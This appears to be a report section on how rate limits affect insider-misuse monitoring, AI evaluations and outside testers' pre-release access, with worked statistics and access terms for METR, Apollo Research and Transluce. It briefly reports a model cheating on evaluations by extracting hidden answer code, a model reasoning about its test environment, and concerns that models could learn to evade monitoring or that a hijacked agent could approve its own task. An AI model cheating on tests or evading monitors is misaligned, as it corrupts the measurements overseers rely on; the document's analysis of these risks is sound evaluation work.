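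A better detection rate hardly changes the ratio of false alarms to true ones. Even if the monitoring caught every malicious user-day, there would still be 1,000 false alarms for each true one. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would reduce the ratio to about 110 to one.

Whether the original ratio is acceptable depends on what the alert might prevent. If each check costs $25, finding one real case costs about $27,800. That is more than the $11,520 of chip time lost in the weekend theft above, but worth paying to catch an attempt to steal the weights of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer could therefore set more sensitive thresholds for access to weights than for chip use.

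A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose each alert is then compared with login and network records, and this check keeps 95% of the real cases and only 1% of the false ones. Over the 500 days, about 100 false alarms and 8.6 true ones remain, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. The staff get one alert every four or five days.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. An evaluation run the night before a release may combine high volume, unusual hours and a new checkpoint. All three have the same innocent cause, so together they are not much stronger evidence than one alone.

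The 90% detection rate also obscures differences between kinds of misuse. Five people who quietly share an account look much the same every day, so a volume threshold that misses them on Monday will probably miss them all month. By contrast, an intruder whom the monitoring had a fresh 90% chance of catching each day would have only a 1% chance of lasting two days.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's later search for incidents in about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, reinforcement learning and other internal work. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken people about 153,000 hours, or more than 75 working years, at one minute each.

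The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but four known cases are a small test. An earlier, narrower search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had left out some in which a model had internet access. Anthropic came across those in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they contained the fourth incident, from January. Because the first stage of the wider search looks for internet access by a model, it would probably miss a person who uses an unreleased model through a borrowed account.

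## Effects on evaluations and experiments

Evaluations, red teaming and training data generation probably cause many of a developer's false alarms, because they all involve bursts of similar or hostile requests. A limit low enough to hinder an attacker can delay this work, and can also change the results without anyone noticing.

### Why legitimate work looks like an attack

Evaluations are repetitive by design. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had models attempt every task five times under each set of conditions and submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each request in such an attempt repeats much of the previous one, so a detector that looks for long series of nearly identical inputs could reasonably flag the attempt.

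Automated red teaming follows the same loop as an attacker's search for a way past a safeguard, and generating training data looks like distillation by an outsider. For example, a developer may have a large model write 200,000 worked solutions to improve a smaller model's mathematics, and a rival trying to copy the large model could send exactly the same prompts. Traffic doesn't show which jobs have permission, so the developer has to record this separately, such as by registering each large job before it starts.

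### How long an evaluation takes under a limit

If a token limit is the only bottleneck, an evaluation takes

time = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt ÷ tokens allowed per minute

An evaluation of 500 tasks, with ten attempts at each and 2 million tokens per attempt, needs 10 billion tokens, which is large but not unusual. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents do technical work by typing commands, has published token totals for two models on version 4.0. The maximum budgets for McFadyen and colleagues' five main benchmarks work out to 54.8 billion tokens per model.

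| Evaluation | Tokens | At 10 million a minute | At 500,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10 billion | 17 hours | 14 days |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 | 6.5 billion | 11 hours | 9 days |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Sonnet 5 | 21.6 billion | 36 hours | 30 days |
| McFadyen and colleagues, one model, at most | 54.8 billion | 3.8 days | 76 days |

These times depend heavily on what the limiter counts. An agent resends its history at every step, so most of its tokens may be cached. If 90% of the 10 billion tokens are cached and the limiter ignores them, the evaluation takes 33 hours at the lower limit instead of 14 days.

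A team with three days left before a release decision can't wait two weeks for an evaluation to finish. At 500,000 tokens a minute, it can use 2.16 billion tokens in those three days. That is enough to make two attempts at each task instead of ten, or to keep ten attempts but cut each one from 2 million tokens to 432,000. Either choice can lower the model's measured ability.

### Refused requests that count as failures

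A rate limit can also distort the score of an evaluation that finishes on time. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had AI agents run the four companies in a simulated supply chain. One model, GPT-6 Luna, hit a limit of 20 requests a minute, and 8 of its 288 calls failed even after retries. The software recorded each failed call as a decision to order nothing and as a broken rule. In a rerun that respected the limit, the model broke a rule once. The rate limit may therefore have caused most of the rule-breaking recorded in the first run.

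The failed calls explained only some of the odd results. Even without failed calls, some pairs of runs with identical settings differed up to 17-fold in how much the companies' orders fluctuated. Amar now records failed calls separately from decisions and publishes their number.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of AI agents, had counted some ungraded attempts as failures. On airline customer-service tasks, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The grader had scored only 51% of the general-purpose agent's attempts, because the agent often ended conversations in a way that did not trigger grading, and the software recorded the rest as failures. The gap disappeared once Liu graded them. Rate limits did not cause this error, but a request refused because of a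 rate limit can also produce a misleading score of zero. Liu recommends publishing the fraction of attempts that the grader scored.

Rate limits can distort tests of safeguards in the same way. Suppose a model complies with 40 of 1,000 hostile prompts. If the limiter blocks 30% of the prompts at random, and the software counts each blocked prompt as a refusal by the model, the measured compliance rate falls from 4% to about 2.8%. Blocked requests can thus make a model look safer than it is, both by understating its ability to do dangerous tasks and by overstating its protection against misuse.

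Leaving out attempts that were cut short by a failed call can bias the score upwards. Suppose one call in 1,000 fails and ends the attempt. An attempt with 20 calls then finishes 98% of the time and one with 200 calls only 82% of the time, so failed calls remove more of the long tasks, which are often harder. If half the tasks are short with an 80% success rate and half are long with a 20% success rate, the score would be 50% if no calls failed. Counting the interrupted attempts as failures gives 47%, and leaving them out gives 53%.

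*TerminalWorld* (2026) therefore reports two scores:

- pass rate = passes ÷ attempts
- resolved rate = passes ÷ (attempts − errors)

The error rate ranged from 2.5% to 5.5% across models. Only failures that occur before the agent can begin count as errors, so a timeout counts against the agent. *InfraBench* (2026) uses the same cutoff. It retries failed setups without scoring them but grades everything that happens after the start, so an agent cannot get another attempt by breaking its own environment. This rule works poorly when a request is refused halfway through an attempt, because the attempt is still graded even though the refusal is usually not the agent's fault.

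### What evaluation software does about refusals

Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, adjusts how many requests it sends at once to avoid rate-limit errors. By default, as UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* explains, it starts with 20 simultaneous requests per model and increases to as many as 100 while the service keeps up. After a rate-limit error, it cuts the number by a fifth, at most once every 15 seconds. It also retries rate-limited requests indefinitely, with waits that grow to about 25 minutes by the tenth retry, so these errors normally delay an evaluation without lowering its score.

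Waiting for the model service can lower the score if an attempt has a deadline. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* distinguishes a time limit, which includes these waits, from a working limit, which excludes them. If an attempt with a 15-minute time limit spends six minutes waiting, the model has nine minutes to work. Inspect still scores attempts that hit a limit, nearly always as incorrect. A working limit keeps waits from using up the model's time, and the guide recommends also setting a longer time limit as a backstop.

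According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect by default stops the evaluation when an attempt ends in an error and doesn't score that attempt. The team can later rerun the failed attempts and keep the rest. The team can also tolerate a certain share of errors, or score attempts that ended in one. Inspect doesn't treat the model's own refusals as errors, so they can be kept separate from a limiter's refusals in the log.

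Rerunning errors can inflate an agent's measured success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of attempts, fails in 30% and crashes in 40% because of a bug in its code. If the software reruns every crash until it gets a result, the measured rate rises from 30% to 50%. The guide recommends checking whether retried attempts score differently from the others.

A very low cap on simultaneous requests can also make an evaluation use more of its allowance. When many attempts share a few connections, the gap between two calls in one attempt may outlast the service's cache, which Anthropic keeps for five minutes. The service then processes the agent's history again and counts it against the input limit.

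### Time limits and token budgets

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. The researchers compared two harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools. With the standard time limits, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in the other. Most of the gap disappeared with time limits up to 32 times as long, so it had mainly reflected speed. A rate limit that slows every call could lower scores on a timed test in the same way.

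Even without a cap, the load on a service may affect evaluation results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* says that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because the model service responds more slowly when it is busy. Anthropic has not measured this effect. It notes that a developer can protect its own evaluations by dedicating hardware to them.

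How much a smaller token budget matters varies greatly between tests. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far larger budgets than evaluators commonly use and measured the gain over the typical budget, or over the top of its range:

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical tokens per attempt | Extended budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
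| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain, with margins of more than 10 points either way, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks. In half of the attempts, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Still, the table shows that a developer short of tokens should cut back on HealthBench before FrontierMath.

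Hacking tests need especially large token budgets. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. Newer models tended to reach higher scores at large budgets, so a cap that was adequate for the last model may be too low to show everything the next one can do.

### Fewer attempts

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts but only about a 10% chance in two. This difference matters a great deal in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, because a real attacker can usually keep trying.

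The calculation assumes that the model has the same 5% chance of solving every task on each attempt. If it always solves 25 of the 500 tasks and never solves the others, its average is also 5%, but extra attempts solve no additional tasks. Real evaluations fall somewhere between these two cases. Before deciding how many attempts to cut, a team can run a small sample of tasks many times to see which case its evaluation is closer to.

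Fewer attempts also make it harder to compare two checkpoints. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks and found that a score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points. If it is 1.5 for each of two checkpoints, and each has *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is

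1.5 × √(2/*n*)

That is 1.5 points with two runs each and 0.67 with ten. A real improvement of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance with two runs and fairly clear with ten.

### Rationing inside AI laboratories

Most published accounts of internal limits concern scarce chips rather than security, but they show how researchers react to caps. The most detailed is Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from October 2026. Ai2, a US nonprofit that develops open AI models, has about 150 researchers who share thousands of chips. At any time, they request two to three times as many chips as Ai2 has available.

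Under Ai2's old rules, each team could protect jobs on a limited number of chips from preemption. Researchers who could not start a debugging job quickly enough ran empty jobs to hold chips until they needed them. Eventually every scheduled job had high priority, and lower-priority work got no chips. Ai2 then gave important projects their own chips, which sat idle whenever those projects had nothing ready to run. Managers now divide up chip time in advance, and the scheduler uses these budgets to choose between waiting jobs.

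According to *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Star, researchers at the former Google Brain laboratory received an internal currency to spend on chips, and chip prices rose and fell with demand. Some researchers pooled their allowances or used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Google still has a pool for individual researchers, but it shrinks when the company trains a large model. In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one training run, and some people abandoned their work. These details come from former employees, several of whom now run startups. Google says it has a rigorous process for giving resources to its most important priorities.

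Safety research can also run short of computing power. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to a team working on how to control very capable AI. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team got far less, and that its share came from a regular budget the company reassessed every quarter. In April, Fortune (2026) found that chips were still in short supply, even for Nvidia's own researchers, and quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling the allocation of chips "pain and suffering".

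*Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini models because demand exceeded capacity, and that Meta told its staff to conserve tokens. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use of AI as bills rose. Both articles are about the use of AI at work in general and contain little about how such caps affect evaluations.

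Researchers' workarounds for these limits would also weaken security monitoring, so a cap that is too tight can make real misuse harder to spot. An empty job that holds chips looks like a fault, and a researcher who uses a colleague's allowance while the colleague is asleep can look like a thief with a stolen account. If every job is marked high priority, investigators can no longer use the label to tell jobs apart.

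### Setting a limit from measured use

OWASP recommends basing limits on records of past use or on the workload that a system should theoretically handle. A developer could do this in four steps:

1. Measure the peak use of each type of user over several weeks, including a release.
2. Choose a cap that leaves room for normal work.
3. Run the limiter in warning mode, in which it logs the requests it would have refused but lets them through.
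4. Correct the cap and enforce it, starting with one group of users.

Past use can understate what people need, because earlier limits or a shortage of chips may have restricted it. A theoretical estimate based on the workload is therefore more useful for planned work. An evaluation that must process 10 billion tokens in 24 hours needs about 6.9 million tokens a minute, or about 8.7 million with a quarter added for retries and delays.

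A developer can test whether a cap on a single attempt changes the score. Anthropic did this with the memory and processor limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When it stopped programs as soon as they exceeded the recommended resources, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut this to 2.1% without measurably changing the model's score. With no cap, errors fell to 0.5%, but the score was 6 points higher than under the strictest setting because the model could use methods that needed more memory. Anthropic considers the threefold allowance a reasonable compromise for this benchmark.

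Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its resource limits by first running the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then choosing settings that did not affect the results, including a time limit of eight hours for every task. A team could set a token cap the same way. If 99% of successful attempts in an uncapped trial finish within 6 million tokens, a cap of 8 million should prevent few successes. The team would need to repeat the trial for a more capable model.

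Warning mode logs which users would have hit the limit, without blocking them. Suppose it logs 40 warnings in two weeks: 37 from two registered evaluations, two from a forgotten script and one from an account nobody can explain. The developer can raise the limit for the evaluations, stop the script and investigate the account. Warning mode offers no protection by itself, so a higher hard cap should stay in force during the trial. It also doesn't test how users' software handles a real refusal, which is a good reason not to start enforcement in the week of a release.

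### Higher limits for work that needs them

No single cap suits both a contractor who grades 500 answers a day and a team that needs 10 billion tokens by the next morning. Suppose the default limit is 500,000 tokens a minute and the model service can spare 10 million. The developer could give the team more in several ways:

| Arrangement | Time for 10 billion tokens | Best suited to | Main drawback |
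|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent higher tier | 17 hours if capacity is free | Teams that run large evaluations every week | A stolen account has the higher limit every day |
| Reserved capacity | 17 hours, even at busy times | Tests that decide a release | Chips may sit idle |
| Overnight queue, ten hours a night | Two nights | Large jobs without an urgent deadline | Fewer staff are awake to respond to alerts |
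| Temporary exemption | 17 hours plus approval | Occasional bursts | People may forget to remove it |

A developer may need to combine these arrangements. A higher tier allows more requests but does not guarantee the capacity to serve them, and a rate limit can stop a team from using capacity it has reserved. Letting other teams borrow reserved chips reduces idle time. The AI video company Runway raised its chip utilisation by more than 20 percentage points this way, according to *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026).

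Overnight queues work well for independent questions but often badly for agents, because each step an agent takes depends on the previous answer. If every batch takes an hour, an agent that needs 60 steps takes two and a half days. Some public services sell a comparable batch mode, which has its own quota and costs less but returns answers more slowly. An overnight queue is safest if staff approve its jobs during the day, so that an intruder who breaks in at midnight can't add new ones.

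A temporary exemption should specify its owner, purpose, account, checkpoint, new rate, total number of tokens and expiry time. The limiter should restore the old limit automatically, because users rarely report having too much access. An account with a permanent limit of 10 million tokens a minute could process 432 billion tokens in a 30-day month. If the higher limit applied for only one day and the default limit for the other 29, the maximum would be about 35 billion, roughly a twelfth as much. Capping the exemption's total at, for example, 12 billion tokens would lower the maximum slightly further.

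Approval must also be quick. If it takes three days, teams will ask for permanent exemptions or keep spare accounts. The developer could approve registered evaluations automatically up to a certain size and require a second person's approval above that.

### Strict or generous defaults

The case for strict defaults is that most users need little and nobody knows in advance which account an attacker will take over. It is strongest for contractors. Suppose a contractor grades 500 answers a day at 2,000 tokens each, or 1 million tokens. A daily quota of 2 million tokens would rarely interfere with this work, but someone who stole the account would need 100 days to generate 200 million tokens, enough for 100,000 answers of that length. Low limits also suit dormant accounts, pipelines without a named owner, and agents that read untrusted web pages.

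The same argument is weak for an evaluation team. Cutting its limit from 10 million to 500,000 tokens a minute would increase the time needed to steal 200 million tokens from 20 minutes to less than seven hours, but it would also lengthen the example evaluation from 17 hours to 14 days. The extra hours help only if someone is likely to notice the theft in that time. A cap on the total tokens for each registered job would protect more and delay the team less.

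Generous limits matter most in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a strict limit can make a model seem safer than it is. If a model fails to carry out a cyberattack in such a test, the developer may conclude that it cannot do so and release it with weaker safeguards. A team that must work under a limit should report its token budget, number of attempts and share of refused requests along with the score.

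Coding agents are harder to set limits for, because a researcher may have good reason to run forty of them for an afternoon, but a malicious file could make them waste tokens or misuse their tools. Each researcher's agents could have a low default limit that the researcher can double for a few hours by confirming the task, which would delay legitimate work by about a minute. The confirmation has to come from outside the agents' environment, or a hijacked agent could confirm the task itself.

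## Access for outside testers before release

When outside testers examine a model before release, the developer sets the time window and rate limit, which determine how much they can run. The developer also chooses the model version and permissions, which determine which questions they can answer with the results.

### How much fits into a window

The most a tester can use is

total tokens = length of the window × rate limit

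At one million tokens a minute, a tester can use 14.4 billion tokens in ten days and 4.3 billion in three. The 10-billion-token evaluation from the previous section takes about a week at this rate, so it fits in ten days but not in three.

Testers will usually get less than the maximum because they also have to set up software and fix bugs. They lose even more if the developer changes the model late. If the developer replaces the checkpoint after six of the ten days, the testers have only 5.8 billion tokens left for the version that the public will get.

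A higher rate limit can't always make up for a shorter testing period. If a red team needs a day to run its attacks, read the transcripts and plan better attacks, it can complete ten rounds in ten days but only three in three days, however many tokens it may use per minute.

The total also limits what testers can conclude when they find nothing. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 5,000 attempts, and each attempt uses 2 million tokens:

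| Window | Attempts | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once | If testers see nothing, the true rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days | 7,200 | 76% | 1 in 2,400 |
| Three days | 2,160 | 35% | 1 in 720 |

The last column uses the statistical rule of thumb that, if *n* independent attempts produce no case of a failure, its true rate is below 3/*n* with about 95% confidence. So after three days without a case, the testers could not rule out a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts.

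### What testers could not establish

There is little public evidence about testers' token allowances, so the effects of version, timing and permissions are easier to document than those of rate limits. One example is METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers. METR then tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

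The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
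| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the long tasks. A larger token allowance might have produced some honest attempts at those tasks, but it would not settle how to score the cheating, and METR does not blame a lack of time or tokens.

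Permissions were a more serious constraint. METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught fairly overt misbehaviour, but worried that further training might teach models to evade it. According to METR, a traditional test before release cannot check whether this has happened, because the testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

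Access can also come too late. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. If so, even an unlimited token allowance in the last week would not have helped.

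An earlier METR project came closer to what Apollo Research wants. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. Conclusions from a fixed window like this go out of date when a developer trains a more capable model, which may happen before the report is published.

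### What rules and standards ask for

The EU's safety and security chapter calls for adequate access and compute budgets for evaluation teams but does not specify how many tokens or requests, so a developer and a tester who both accept it can still disagree about whether three days at one million tokens a minute is enough. The EU's AI Office has also held a workshop on who should count as a qualified, independent evaluator, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

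Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself, without the developer arranging the evaluation. The detailed procedure was still a draft in April 2026, when the Future of Life Institute commented on it in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The procedure would be a natural place to set a minimum testing period or request rate.

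Evaluation organisations have written their own standard, AEF-1, whose full title refers to "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, it came out on 4 December 2025 and includes a checklist. Its publisher is the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce founded and chairs.

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want companies to give evaluators "access equivalent to that of their own highly privileged employees". That access would include the systems, data, tools and physical spaces that senior staff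 use for comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' sensitive data.

The letter contains no minimum for compute, time or request rates, but testers can measure whether their access is equivalent to that of the company's own team. It is not equivalent if, for example, the company's team can use 10 million tokens a minute for an assessment and outside testers can use only 1 million for the same one.

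Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said there were no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should have access to, and no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

Three days later, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Continuous access would also let testers do more under a low rate limit. At 100,000 tokens a minute, a team can use almost 13 billion tokens in 90 days, nearly as many as in ten days at 1 million tokens a minute. A low rate puts less strain on the developer's chips and lets a thief take less per hour, but it is little use for testing a new checkpoint that the company wants to release next week.

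### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but it cannot veto the assessments, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) on the French technology site Clubic. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

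"Employee-like" describes the kind of access outside testers get but not how much, because employees have quotas too. An outsider with an ordinary researcher's quota could read every relevant document and still be unable to run a large evaluation. Anthropic also treats information about its compute as too commercially sensitive to share publicly, so it might be reluctant to let evaluators publish their quotas.

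METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much redaction can matter. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made, so readers at least know that they are relying on METR's judgement for much of the case.

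OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI groups its protocols under six headings, including scoping, the on-site environment and publication, but none is about compute or rate limits.

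Some of the agreements do mention compute, though not in numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's wording for two of them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a third:

| Assessor | Access | Terms on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing" |
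| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Work takes place within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" |
| Transluce | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and selected alignment evaluations | OpenAI covers the cost |

The wording for Apollo Research is the most generous because it ties compute to what the tests need, but it doesn't specify who decides what they need. Under METR's terms, the resources must be negotiated. Transluce doesn't have to pay for compute, but its published terms include no token allowance or rate limit.

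The length of access also differs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and plans a more complete assessment in early 2027.

Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

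Transluce may test at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about such models, so its public report will cover only released ones. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may report the refusal.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce also says its own pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

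### Who should decide how large a test is

Developers have good reasons to limit outsiders' access. The most systematic public account of the security risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published in May by the British security think tank RUSI. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The risks include theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, stolen credentials, accidental exposure and access that continues after the work ends. An expiry date directly addresses the last risk, and time-bound access is among the principles behind the paper's recommended controls.

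A rate limit mainly slows attempts to reconstruct a model's capabilities. If someone steals a tester's account with a limit of one million tokens a minute and uses nearly all of it for output, they can collect about 7.2 million answers of 2,000 tokens each in ten days. That is more than half the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February. A three-day window would yield about 2.2 million. In a similar case, outsiders reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos model through a contractor's access.

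The other reason to limit outside testers' access is capacity. If a model service can spare 10 million tokens a minute, three outside teams with 1 million each use 30% of it, probably in the same days before release when the developer's own evaluators need it most. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says developers may engage assessors when, and in as much depth as, they expect will provide meaningful signals.

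Outside testers object to letting developers decide how much testing they can do. A developer has an interest in tests that end before its planned release date, and a smaller test finds fewer problems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators get too few resources. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the broader complaint that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than many other technologies.

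A developer can control security without choosing the sample size, so these positions conflict less than they seem to. The tester could state in advance how many attempts the question requires and how many tokens they will use. The developer could then choose the account, the hours and the peak rate, and set an expiry date that leaves enough time to finish the test. If the developer refuses the full amount, the tester could publish the request and the refusal, as Transluce plans to do with its requests for access.

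That remedy depends on testers being willing to complain. Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that they are. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he argues that AEF-1 cannot stop companies from using the prospect of future access to influence present evaluations. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator fears that the company won't invite him back unless his report is glowing. The example is not evidence that this has happened, but the incentive is plausible, and it would discourage testers from asking for more tokens as well as from writing critical reports.

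The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would handle accreditation and funding, so that evaluators would depend less on the companies. It would not solve the problem of capacity, because as long as only the developer holds the weights, even a well-funded tester needs the developer to run the model. A minimum rate would therefore have to come from a contract or a regulator.

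### Who can read the testers' prompts

A tester's prompts show which weaknesses the tester is looking for and how. If the developer's staff read the prompts during the test, they could fix those particular failures without fixing the underlying problem. The prompts could also end up in training data by accident, and the next model might then recognise the test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment but does not attribute this to leaked prompts.

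Much of the published material on confidentiality is about protecting developers' information rather than testers'. In February 2026, for example, METR explained how it protects developers' confidential information. Transluce may use some of its own tools and evaluations at OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies the devices and infrastructure. The published terms don't specify whether OpenAI may read or keep Transluce's prompts.

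A developer can enforce a rate limit without reading a tester's prompts, but may want to read them if an account behaves oddly, because a thief could be using it. The developer and tester could agree that the developer stores the prompts separately, opens them only after a specific alert, tells the tester when it does so, and never uses them for training. They should also agree on what happens after a false alarm. If the developer suspends an account for one day of a three-day test, the tester loses a third of the testing time unless the developer extends the test.

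Testers can also keep some of the test questions from the developer. If a model scores 60% on a set of safety questions, and its successor scores 90% on the same questions but only 65% on new ones of equal difficulty, most of the improvement is probably specific to questions the developer has seen.

### Safe harbours for uninvited researchers

Most researchers are never invited to test an unreleased model. They study public services instead, where attacking a safeguard may break the terms of use. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for this work. AI companies would make a legal promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find, and a technical promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts.

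A company that wants to keep the technical promise needs a way to tell good-faith researchers from attackers, such as advance registration or a quick appeal after a suspension.

Legal protection for outside testers gained support but did not become standard practice. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where participants repeated the call for it. At the workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticised the way companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". In September 2026, the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter were still asking for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, even for evaluators invited by companies.

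A safe harbour also doesn't give anyone access to a model under development or raise a rate limit.
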